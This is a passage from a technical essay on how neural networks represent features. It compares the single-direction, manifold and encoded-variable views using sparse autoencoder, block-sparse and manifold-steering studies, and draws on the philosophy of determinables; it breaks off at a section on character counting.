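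These results are for units that are either on or off. Neurons with graded, noisy firing are harder to analyse, but the number of dimensions still matters. *Neuronal Tuning* (Zhang and Sejnowski, 1999) derives a general rule in which the effect of tuning width on accuracy depends on the dimension of the encoded variable. *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces* (Brown and Bäcker, 2006) extends that work to quantities with a limited range, and finds that narrow tuning is better in one and two dimensions, while an intermediate width is best in three or more. *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves* (Pouget and colleagues, 1999) warns that there is no general answer, because whether narrow or wide tuning is better depends on how the noise in different neurons is correlated.

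Precision is a poor explanation for broad, overlapping features when the variable has one dimension, like a weekday, a temperature or a number of characters. It works better for two-dimensional variables, such as the position of a star, at least if the units are on/off. Hinton and colleagues offer another reason for overlap, which applies in any number of dimensions. If similar items share active units, whatever the network learns about one carries over to the others. For example, learning that chimpanzees like onions makes the network more likely to infer that gorillas do too. But overlap also makes it harder for the network to treat neighbouring values very differently or to represent several values at once. To represent several at once, as a rough rule, the range of values that activates each unit should be no wider than the usual distance between items present together.

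Hinton and colleagues assume that the units in coarse coding jointly encode a variable, even though each unit stands for a yes-or-no property, namely that the dot is inside a certain zone. They start with a feature that has continuous parameters, such as position and orientation, and ask how well the units encode them. The form of the units therefore can't settle whether the property view or the variable view is right. A dictionary with ten overlapping features for the character count, like the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, fits both.

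The same holds for variables that are not continuous. Hinton and colleagues suggest assigning each unit a set of items, so that the active units identify the item their sets have in common. Three on/off units have eight possible patterns, enough to distinguish the seven days of the week. One unit might be on from Monday to Thursday, another on Monday, Tuesday, Friday and Saturday, and the third on Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday. Monday is the only day with all three units on, but each unit is also on for other days. So even if every feature in a network were a yes-or-no property, each value of a variable might not have its own feature.

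### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024, Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that his field was relying on a much stronger claim than its evidence supported. Researchers had good evidence for the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that some concepts have directions. Many of their plans depended on the strong version, and also on each direction having one meaning that people can understand. Smith called these two assumptions together the strong feature hypothesis. If it were true, a long enough list of features would describe a network completely, and researchers could look for dangerous features by reading through the list.

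Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts in only one way. "Dog" might be one concept or a compound of many breeds. Suppose a network stores coloured shapes using three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large dictionary could instead learn nine entries, one for each combination, such as red circles, and would then describe how the network works less accurately than a dictionary of six. In the extreme, it could learn one entry for every example in the data. It could also learn more than seven entries for the days of the week.

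A defender can reply that "dog" and "greyhound" may both be features, because a thing can have a general property and a more specific one at once. I think this reply is right, but accepting it means giving up the idea that there is a single correct list of features.

 

Smith also argues that a feature's meaning depends on what the network does with it. Researchers usually interpret a dictionary feature by reading the texts that activate it most. But a variable that counts the steps in an internal procedure could have a clear function and still correspond to nothing in those texts. In small models, Smith found features that helped track whether a noun was singular or plural, though their top examples suggested something narrower. This is an objection to labelling directions by their top examples more than to directions themselves, since researchers can also label a feature by intervening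 on it and watching what changes.

A further argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system can know something without storing it explicitly. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess partly by searching through possible continuations. It may prefer one move to another because that move led to better results in a long search, and it may have no internal state that encodes the reason. If the same thing happens in language models, a complete list of their features would omit some of their knowledge. But a list of circles or variables would omit it too, so this argument gives no reason to prefer either to properties.

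When Smith was asked what would count against the strong hypothesis, he suggested a structure that clearly serves some algorithm but doesn't fit the model of single directions, such as the circles of Engels and colleagues. He added that someone could always defend the hypothesis by loosening the definition of a feature. Olah's collection of rays can be used this way, but it keeps every feature one-dimensional only by allowing infinitely many of them, and nobody can read through an infinite list. Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident that the strong hypothesis is wrong, though he still considers SAEs useful for exploration.

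### How many dictionary entries a circle can absorb

If a dictionary has to describe a continuous curve with separate entries, it may use up entries that could have gone to other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They treat SAE training as a problem of dividing N entries among the features in the data so as to minimise

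p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …,

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of entries it receives, and Lᵢ is the remaining loss, which combines reconstruction error with the penalty for using entries. The model assumes that each entry serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces, neither of which is strictly true of real SAEs.

A yes-or-no feature needs one SAE entry, and a second brings no benefit. If all features were like this, an SAE with N entries would learn the N most common ones. But when Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added entries, up to dozens, because each entry could cover a shorter arc. If a feature like this is common, adding more entries for it can reduce the loss more than adding a first entry for a rare feature.

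How serious the problem becomes depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of entries it receives. The number of features the SAE discovers then grows in proportion to its size N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were yes-or-no, an SAE with 100 million entries discovered just 3 million features, and nearly all the other entries went to the manifold.

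Michaud and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that this happens in practice. The circles and spheres that caused the problem were hollow, with every point at the same distance from the centre. When they let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if the feature varied in intensity, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra entries after about two per dimension. The SAEs had probably learned a set of axes, with one entry for each axis's positive side and one for its negative side. The weekday circles in GPT-2 do vary in intensity, so the case with varying distances may be more realistic.

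Both outcomes are a problem for anyone who wants to identify features from a dictionary's entries. On a hollow circle, the number of entries an SAE uses for the circle depends on the size of the dictionary. On a circle with varying intensity, an SAE might use four entries that together locate every point, but none of them need correspond to a value that anyone would name. However, the artificial circles had points all the way round, and an SAE may behave differently when the data contain only seven clusters.

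In real networks, many entries crowded onto one curve should point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and found few entries with a very close neighbour. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 entries had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one they examined, each such neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired in over 250 million tokens. Many of the live entries responded to single digits or letters, and they wondered whether the SAE had begun to tile a curve there and then stopped. In InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of entries did have very close neighbours, but some of these could be duplicates, which that type of SAE does little to prevent.

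## The view that the manifold is the unit

When an SAE uses dozens of entries for one curve, Bhalla and colleagues take the curve to be the feature and the entries to be fragments of it. They think curved structures are "likely to be the unit of computation", and that researchers who inspect one direction at a time will miss or misread them. The three main papers for this view appeared between April and June 2026 and come from overlapping teams at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

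### An activation as a sum of points

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation x as

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …,

where each term is a point on a different manifold and only a few manifolds contribute to any one activation. For "On Monday it was 40 degrees", the sum might contain a point from the weekday manifold, a point from the temperature manifold, and nothing from the manifold for colour. Most older methods for finding curved structure in data assign each data point to a single surface, so they can't handle a sum like this.

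If every manifold is a ray from zero, each term is a strength times a fixed direction, and the view reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. On a weekday circle, the direction varies with the day. If the strength also varies, as it does in GPT-2, the manifold is a cone with two coordinates, one for the day and one for the strength.

Bhalla and colleagues use the model as a working assumption and don't claim that real networks satisfy it. The model also doesn't settle the dispute with the property view, because seven rays that never occur together fit the equation as well as one cone does. Evidence for the cone has to come from how dictionaries and networks behave.

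### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if the same small group of entries fires for every point on it and only their strengths change. The group needs as many entries as the manifold has embedding dimensions, so two for a flat circle and three for a helix. (A real SAE needs a few more because its strengths can't be negative, so two entries can reach only part of a circle around zero.) They prove that an SAE with an ideal method for choosing the strengths captures a manifold if its dictionary contains such a group, reconstructs the points accurately, and has no two entries that are too similar. For a circle, the cosine similarity between any two entries must be below 1/3. Seven entries aimed at the seven weekdays would break this condition, since neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.62.

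If the entries specialise in different stretches of the manifold instead, they tile it. In the purest form of tiling, called shattering, each entry covers its own stretch and stops firing where the next one starts. In dilution, several entries fire at every point, the set changes gradually along the manifold, and the total number of entries is much larger than the embedding dimension. Reconstruction can be accurate in all these cases, but under capture the entries all fire together, under shattering no two do, and under dilution only some pairs do.

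Bhalla and colleagues produced all three patterns with artificial data. They made 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, helices, spheres and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points from four of these manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They then trained SAEs with 512 entries and varied how many entries could fire at once, from 3 to 25. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when about four entries could fire. When fewer could fire, unrelated manifolds shared entries and each manifold shattered. When many more could fire, the SAEs diluted the manifolds.

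They trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined variables such as temperature, age, year and colour. For each variable, they picked the most useful SAE entries one at a time and measured how well the chosen entries reconstructed the manifold. The fit kept improving until the number of entries was well above the embedding dimension, then levelled off, so they concluded that current SAEs dilute manifolds. For the year variable, most SAEs had some entries that fired on years with the same last digit and others that tracked the decade. A defender of the property view might be content with that, since "ends in 7" and "in the 1980s" are properties people actually use.

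Researchers can sometimes reassemble a diluted manifold by working out which entries belong together. Engels and colleagues had grouped entries with similar directions. In a small test on colours, days and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues found that patterns of joint firing identified the groups, while similarity of direction did not. Their procedure also found a manifold they had not been looking for, which tracks how imprecise a scientific measurement is. The manifold view can therefore cover variables that no one thought of in advance, although Bhalla and colleagues describe this kind of regrouping as unreliable.

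### Unstable dictionaries and brittle steering

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn different dictionaries. This is awkward for the view that the entries are the network's real features, but expected on the manifold view. One SAE might cover a curve with ten entries, another might use ten entries centred halfway between the first ten, and both would describe the curve equally well. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs, the directions matched poorly, but the layout of points within a single manifold was very similar across SAEs. That similarity is weaker evidence for the manifold view than it may seem, because an SAE that reconstructs points accurately has to preserve their layout. Good SAEs would therefore produce similar layouts even if manifolds had no special status.

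The view also offers an explanation of why increasing a single dictionary entry often has weak or erratic effects. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1, and Tuesday is 51 degrees further round, at (0.62, 0.78). Adding the Tuesday vector to Monday gives (1.62, 0.78), which is only halfway round to Tuesday and 1.8 times as far from the centre as either day. Adding it three times gives a point at 39 degrees, but 3.7 times as far from the centre. To reach Tuesday, we also have to remove Monday, which requires knowing that the two entries belong to the same circle.

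### Dictionaries made of blocks

If manifolds are the units, a dictionary should list manifolds. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a tool called the block-sparse featurizer. Its dictionary entries are small groups of directions, called blocks, and each block switches on or off as a whole. The length of a block's contribution measures how strongly a concept is present, and the contribution's position within the block gives the concept's value. On artificial sums of manifolds, single blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in a manifold's contribution, compared with about 53 per cent for an SAE.

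The artificial data obeyed the equation that the tool assumes, so results on real networks matter more. For DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, Fel and colleagues calculated how many bits each kind of dictionary needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 blocks are on, with three directions each. Identifying those blocks takes about 78 bits, whereas identifying 30 out of 3,000 separate directions takes about 239. An SAE might need fewer than 30 directions, so blocks aren't guaranteed to need fewer bits. But they gave shorter descriptions at every dictionary size tested, and blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest. Bricken and colleagues had proposed using description length to define features, and in this vision model that criterion favours groups of directions over single ones.

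Fel and colleagues also returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They found one block, of up to 16 dimensions, that was active for curves at every orientation. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, 59 per cent of the variation in the block's contribution followed a loop that went round once, 18 per cent a loop that went round twice, and 12 per cent a loop that went round three times. The second loop returns to its start after half a turn, which would explain why some families of neurons respond identically to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate detectors SAEs find are an artefact of the method. However, their own tool can only return blocks, just as an SAE can only return directions. And the ten curve neurons, each with its own activation function, are part of the network whichever tool we use.

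Blocks have not made dictionaries fully stable either. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained one version of the tool ten times on artificial data, changing only the random seed. Segments, spheres, helices and tori almost always ended up in a single block, but some other shapes took one block in some runs and two in others. This happened even when there were exactly as many blocks as manifolds. A new rule for choosing between overlapping blocks raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent. Jerpelea and Ananthram also found that most features in real vision models were spread over several blocks. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) obtained more coherent blocks by using labelled objects in photographs to guide training, but their method requires a researcher to decide in advance what many of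 the units should represent.

### Curves in activations and curves in outputs

Results about dictionaries depend on the tools as well as the networks. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested networks more directly in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They examined whether the shape of a model's activations predicts what the model does when someone moves those activations.

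They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" For each possible answer, they averaged the layer-28 activations over the questions with that answer, reduced the averages to 64 principal components, and fitted a smooth curve through them in order. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, treating each output as a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for everything else. The model usually puts most of its probability on one day and much of the rest on neighbouring days, so the outputs for weekdays also form a loop, as do those for months. The outputs for letters and ages form open curves.

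Wurgaft and colleagues then compared the fitted curve with a straight line in three ways. The first pair of columns below shows how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve. The second pair shows how far outputs strayed from the output curve during steering, where lower is better. The third pair shows how closely paths found by working backwards from the outputs, and straight lines, matched the activation curve (R²).

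| Answers | Distance correlation: curve | straight | Straying of outputs: curve | straight | Match to activation curve: worked backwards | straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The distance correlations are impressive, but part of the agreement comes from the method. On an open curve fitted in a given order, distance along the curve can only grow as we move further along the order. Distances along two such curves will therefore correlate closely unless one is stretched very unevenly. The fitting order does not produce this agreement in straight-line distances. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that researchers using the method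 must supply the labelled averages, their order, and the choice between a loop and an open curve.

The steering experiments are harder to explain away. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, for example, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with 50 successive points, either along the curve or along a straight line, and recorded the output at each point. Along the curve, probability shifted to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. Along straight lines, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, which they call teleportation, and near the middle the combined probability of unrelated tokens sometimes exceeded that of any single day, month, letter or age. They measured the distance between an output p and the nearest point q on the output curve as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when they match. Over the whole path, steering along straight lines took outputs about 2.8 times as far from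 the output curve as steering along the activation curve.

However, the curve from Tuesday to Friday passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, so on any view of the unit we would expect the answers "Wednesday" and "Thursday" at those points. The stretches between the averages are more informative, and the results there depend on the layer. Gupta and colleagues found a step-like change when they steered at layer 2 and a smoother one at layer 28.

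Working backwards from outputs to activations relies less on the fitted activation curve. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched within 32 of the principal components for activations that would produce those outputs. The search aimed only to match the outputs, but the paths it found bent much like the activation curve. The match was less close for ages.

They extended the method to a two-dimensional variable defined by the prompt. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave a language model a long sequence of words from a random walk over the grid. The activations formed a curved sheet. Steering along one of the sheet's coordinates moved the model's predictions up or down the grid with little effect on their left-right position.

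In a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley, steering the activations along a curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering them along a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump. Distances again correlated at 0.99 along the curve, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. But Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the car's "output" probabilities from distances between activations, so the video frames are better evidence than this correlation.

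Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the right units for causal analysis are "intrinsic coordinates on manifolds". Oozeer and colleagues make the weaker claim that a low-dimensional approximation is useful, whether or not a true smooth manifold exists. They reran the four language tasks with a learned map in place of labelled averages. The learned map produced outputs closer to natural ones than the fitted curves did for weekdays and months, but further from them for letters and ages. In all four tasks, the variable is also the answer the model is about to give. Wurgaft and colleagues left traits such as sycophancy, and variables that a model uses only in intermediate steps, to future work.

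### One variable, many shapes

The main objection to treating the manifold as the unit is that a single variable can have several manifolds. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) reports that language models reshape a manifold between the token where it first appears and later tokens, and that the new shape depends on the question. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B places the months on a circle at the token that names the month, although the model adds months in base ten.

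Shapes also differ between variables and between models. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) studied bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. It found one-dimensional curves tiled by features when the model could compute the value from the token itself. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract it from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. For indentation, the curve twisted much more strongly in Qwen than in Gemma.

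If each of these shapes is a unit, the month of the year is dozens of units, because Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a prompt has many token positions. Single directions have the same problem, since Monday's direction at layer 5 may differ from its direction at layer 25. The objection therefore doesn't favour the property view over the manifold view, but it does favour treating the variable as the unit.

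Some manifolds may keep their shape across tasks better than they keep their location. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) compared how models arrange numbers in different tasks, such as comparing two numbers or finding the next one. It shifted, rotated and rescaled the arrangements to match, which left an average mismatch of only about 0.010, where zero is a perfect match. A defender could count these arrangements as one manifold that the model stores in several places, but that argument would not work for the months, where the shape changes too.

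The best reply accepts that there are many units. A layer receives a vector rather than a month, and what it can compute from the vector depends on the local shape. A single threshold can select any set of days if their directions are perpendicular, but only neighbouring days if they lie on a flat circle. A change in shape between layers therefore means that the network has computed something. One example is converting a position on a circle of months into a number that the model can add in base ten. An explanation that mentions only "the month" at both stages omits this step.

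The evidence for this reply is still limited. Bassi and Tomar found that removing the directions a manifold occupies reduced probe accuracy far more than removing random directions. That shows where the information is, but not that later layers use the manifold's shape. Wurgaft and colleagues found that outputs followed the local shape, but they intervened at layer 28 of 32, where little computation remains.

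Even if the reply is right, it shows only that the manifold is the unit for explaining one step at one place in the network. To follow August through the whole calculation, a researcher still has to match the circle at the input with the base-ten code at layer 18, and the two shapes have nothing in common except that both encode the month.

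## The view that the encoded variable is the unit

If the variable is basic, there is a simple account of how Llama-3.1-8B handles months. The feature is the month throughout, and the circle and the base-ten code are two ways of storing it. Philosophers distinguish a representation's content, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is the physical thing that does the representing. The word "August", the numeral 8 and a square on a wall planner are very different vehicles that can all have the same content.

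A vehicle need not share the properties of its content. The word "long" is short, and a network could represent the days of the week, which have a fixed order, by seven vectors in no order. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser makes a related point about mental kinds. According to a review of his 2014 book *The Logical Structure of Kinds* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that pain varies along different dimensions from the physical states that realise it. Similarly, days of the week differ only in their position in the week, while activations in Mistral 7B can vary along 4,096 dimensions.

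### From values to vectors

Modell and colleagues formalize this view by defining a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. Every input in which the feature is present has exactly one of these values. The definition doesn't mention activations. For dates, the values are the days of the year, and the distance is the number of days between two dates, counted the shorter way around the year. For a classification such as types of animal, the distance could be the number of steps between two types on a family tree.

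The continuous correspondence hypothesis is the assumption that a variable's values and the vectors of length 1 that represent them match one to one and continuously. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the vectors have the same connections and holes as the values, but the hypothesis doesn't determine the distances between them. The vectors for the dates of the year would have to form a closed loop, for example, but the loop could be crooked, and January could take up half of it.

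To say something about distances, Modell and colleagues add a second assumption about cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If two values are close together, at a distance d, they assume that

cosine similarity = g(d²),

where g is a smooth function that decreases as d² increases from zero. Since the vectors have length 1, the straight-line distance between them satisfies

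(straight-line distance)² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)·d²,

where g′(0), the slope of g at zero, is negative. A small step d between values therefore produces a step of about √(−2g′(0))·d between vectors. A long path consists of many small steps, and the errors disappear as the steps shrink. This gives their theorem:

length of path on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length of path among the values.

Suppose the dates lie evenly on a flat circle of radius 1. Two dates d days apart are separated by an angle of 2πd/365, so the factor is 2π/365, or about 0.017 per day. For two dates half a year apart, the path along the circle is about 3.14 long, but the straight line between them is only 2. The theorem therefore applies to distances along the curve, not across it.

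The theorem also allows different vehicles to represent the same variable. Suppose we combine the circle, in equal parts, with a second circle in other dimensions that goes round twice a year. The result is a twisted loop about 1.6 times as long, and distances along it are still proportional to days. The flat circle and the twisted loop would both represent the date.

However, the theory barely constrains how a network represents weekdays. Any seven distinct vectors satisfy the first assumption, and if there is nothing between Monday and Tuesday, there is no continuous path between them whose length we could measure.

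### Colours, years and dates

Modell and colleagues tested their assumptions on three variables. For colours and dates, they used an OpenAI model that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, which can be treated as a point. They gave it dates such as "1st January" and sentences that named a colour, leaving out very bright or weakly saturated colours. The points for dates and the points for colours each formed a rough loop, and the colours followed the order of the colour wheel. For years, they reused the twentieth-century cluster that Engels and colleagues had found in GPT-2.

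They estimated distance along each curve by linking every point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the links on the shortest route between two points. The years lay along their curve in almost exactly chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. For dates, distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them.

The plain difference between two years fitted poorly, because recent years were further apart on the curve. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, and got a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. They chose this formula after the plain difference had failed, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. For colours, they call the match between distances only weakly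 plausible.

The dates and colours fitted only after the researchers reduced the points to the first few principal components, and the components they dropped often had clear structure too. They suspect that similarity in the models is much richer than any of these simple distances. Estimating distances was also delicate because one false link between two parts of a curve creates a shortcut, and they often had to remove such links by hand. They didn't intervene on the vectors, so the tests show how the vectors are arranged but not whether a model uses the arrangement.

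### Finding one variable among many

An activation for "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" contains much more than the song's release date. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) treats the activation as φ(z) + η, where φ(z) is what the date z contributes and η is everything else. Under the paper's definition, any one-to-one map from values to vectors represents the variable, so one variable can have many representations.

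To estimate φ, Modell introduces a method called the Manifold Probe. An ordinary linear probe looks for a weighted sum of the activation's entries that predicts the year. The Manifold Probe looks for whichever function f of the year a weighted sum can predict best. Over many examples with known years zᵢ and activations xᵢ, it minimises

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)²,

with penalties for large weights w and for functions that bend sharply. The function must have an average of zero and a variance of one, since otherwise a constant would win. The probe then finds the next best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Lastly, it uses regression to find the direction u in which each function moves the activation. The estimated manifold is

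φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

The shape of a variable's representation depends on which functions of the variable a later layer can read with a weighted sum. Defenders of the variable view have a reason to care about shape, because two representations can have the same content but make different facts about it easy to read.

Modell applied the probe to layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The function that the probe predicted best was close to the year itself. The first five functions separated the decades after they were rotated to be as close to zero as possible over most of the range. On works that the probe had not seen, it predicted 34 to 44 per cent of the variation in these functions. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the rotated functions picked out individual states. The probe also predicted one function of location better than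 it predicted latitude or longitude, the coordinates people use.

Modell then steered the model toward a target year z by adding 100·φ(z) to the activation at the last token of the title, for each of 1,400 works. This made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of the target. The effect peaked at layers 8 and 14, disappeared by layer 20 of 32, and varied a good deal with the target year. Here the date had to influence a later token, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had steered answers the model was about to give.

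The method assumes that the date is statistically independent of everything else in the activation, which is unlikely for songs. A disco song probably comes from the 1970s, so the probe's directions for the 1970s may partly encode disco. Adding the vector for disco could also make the model answer "1977".

### Determinables and determinates

The idea that red, green and blue are values of one thing has a long history in philosophy. In *Logic, Part I* (1921), the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson called colour a determinable and red one of its determinates. The terms are relative, since red is also a determinable with scarlet as one of its determinates.

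Johnson compared the sentences "Red is a colour" and "Plato is a man". Plato belongs with other men because they share some characteristic. Johnson argued that red and green share no further characteristic that makes them colours, and that they are grouped by the special way in which they differ. Colours exclude one another, so a surface can't be both red and blue at once, though it can be both red and circular. We can also compare the differences among colours, since red is further from yellow than from orange, but we can't make such a comparison between a colour and a shape.

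A determinate, such as red, is not its determinable, colour, plus an extra ingredient. Jessica Wilson's *Determinables and Determinates*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that we can't subtract colour from red and find something left over. Some philosophers identify a determinable with a list of alternatives, so that to be coloured is to be red or blue or green and so on. A defender of the property view could treat weekdays the same way, as a list of Monday or Tuesday and so on. But "red or round" is also a list of alternatives, so the defender must add that the items on the list resemble and exclude one another, and the variable was supposed to explain those facts.

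Determinables can have several dimensions. Johnson noted that colours vary in hue, brightness and saturation, which can change more or less independently but never occur apart. Funkhouser turned this into a model in 2006, with each dimension as an axis of a space. An exact shade is a point in that space, red is a region, and scarlet is a smaller region inside it. Red and blue exclude each other because their regions don't overlap.

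David Denby's 2001 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is even closer to the one used for neural networks. Denby defines a determinable as a set of points with distances between them, together with a function that assigns a point to each thing. Replacing "thing" with "input" gives nearly the same definition as Modell and colleagues use.

The philosophical account counts features differently from the test that Engels and colleagues proposed. Johnson treats mutual exclusion between properties as a mark of their belonging to one determinable, but under the test it is a reason to split a feature. The test also splits a feature whose parts are statistically independent. If hue and brightness were independent in a model's activations, they would count as two features under the test, but Johnson would still count one colour, because nothing has a hue without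 a brightness.

### How well the account fits

Colour fits the account best, since philosophers largely built it around colour. But although a red car has some exact shade, the words "a red car" don't specify one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar case, an imagined speckled hen with no definite number of spots. A network that reads "a red car" may represent red without representing any shade, in which case the content is a region rather than a point. Modell and colleagues gave each colour name one exact hue in their colour test, so they did not examine this possibility.

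The days of the week fit too, because Johnson allowed for determinates that form a discrete series, where each has a next one, and for series that form a cycle. The days exclude one another, and Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. "Weekend" is a determinable whose determinates are Saturday and Sunday. In Mistral 7B, it lies between those two days on the circle, but a set of only the seven days doesn't include it. To include it, we would have to add less specific values to the set, perhaps by arranging the values in a tree.

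Uncertain estimates are harder for this account to handle. Suppose a model has seen a song mentioned only a few times. If it represents the release date as "some time in the 1980s", the content is a region, which the account can handle. But the model might instead assign 70% to 1984 and 30% to 1985, and a region containing both years leaves out those weights. Specifying the weights for 70 possible years takes 69 numbers, whereas specifying a single year takes one. If we treat the whole set of weights as the feature, its values are no longer years.

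Wilson argues that a thing can have a determinable without having exactly one determinate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an iridescent feather looks red from one angle and blue from another, so it is coloured but has no single colour. A model could likewise represent a release date without settling on a year, but this doesn't account for the 70 and the 30. Determinates also don't always exclude one another. A sauce can be both sweet and sour, and a prompt about two meetings may require a network to represent two weekdays at once.

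### Whether Monday or the weekday does the causal work

When researchers replace Monday with Thursday and the answer changes, we can ask whether the answer depended on the determinable, the day of the week, or on the determinate, Monday. Crane (2007), in *Causation and determinable properties*, raises the same puzzle by asking whether an imaginary bull enraged by a scarlet cape charged because the cape was red or because it was scarlet.

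Stephen Yablo argues that a cause should be proportional to its effect. In his example, a bull charges at a scarlet cape. If the cape hadn't been scarlet, it would have been another shade of red, and the bull would still have charged. If it hadn't been red, the bull would have stayed calm. Red is therefore a better candidate for the cause than scarlet. For a network, the right level would then depend on the question. If we ask whether a bank is open, changing Saturday to Sunday may not change the answer, so the cause is "weekend". If we ask which day comes two days after Saturday, the cause is "Saturday".

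Crane rejects this answer and argues that only the most specific properties are causes. Someone who is exactly 185 centimetres tall is also tall, over 150 centimetres, over 160 centimetres, and so on. The exact height makes all these descriptions true, so we don't need to add a separate property for each. If causes are the properties that make descriptions true, then only the exact height is a cause. By this reasoning, the cause is Monday rather than the day of the week, which fits the property view.

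This argument doesn't extend to showing that even Monday is too general. Each sentence about Monday produces a slightly different activation, but these activations all encode the same day. They are different vehicles for the same content, not more specific kinds of Monday. Critics of Yablo similarly object to treating brain states as determinates of pain, because two brain states can differ without differing as pains.

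Wilson and others defend a view on which we don't have to choose between red and scarlet as the cause, because the causal powers of red are some of the powers of scarlet. A pigeon trained to peck at anything red will peck at a scarlet patch because of a power that red and scarlet share. A pigeon trained to peck only at scarlet responds to a power that red lacks.

These arguments concern single events, but a variable is most useful for explaining a pattern across many events. Wilson notes in *Fundamental Determinables* (2012) that philosophers commonly take determinates to be more basic than determinables, but scientific laws are a reason to doubt this. Newton's law of gravitation relates mass, distance and force, and it covers combinations of values that have never occurred. In the weekday task, "Monday and two days give Wednesday" is one of 49 facts. If a network had memorised them separately,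 its use of individual days would explain everything it did, but if one mechanism handles all the days, the 49 facts have a common explanation, and stating it requires the variable.

Some evidence suggests a common mechanism for numbers. Feucht and colleagues removed a few neurons from Llama-3.1-8B and found that they mattered for sums in general, which would be surprising if the model stored each sum separately. The evidence is weaker for weekdays, because a single rule for adding days would also cover the seven-day problems, which Mistral 7B always failed.

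## The view that both descriptions hold: counting characters in a line

The property, manifold and variable views each treat one description as basic. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line of text. They argue that in this case, at least, a family of discrete features and a continuous curve describe the same thing, so there is no need to choose between them.

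Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that trains on them has to predict line breaks. A person can see that a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. In one prompt, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line, whereas a shorter word such as "tin" would fit.

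The model therefore has to count the characters in the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it hasn't yet written. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### From token lengths to a count

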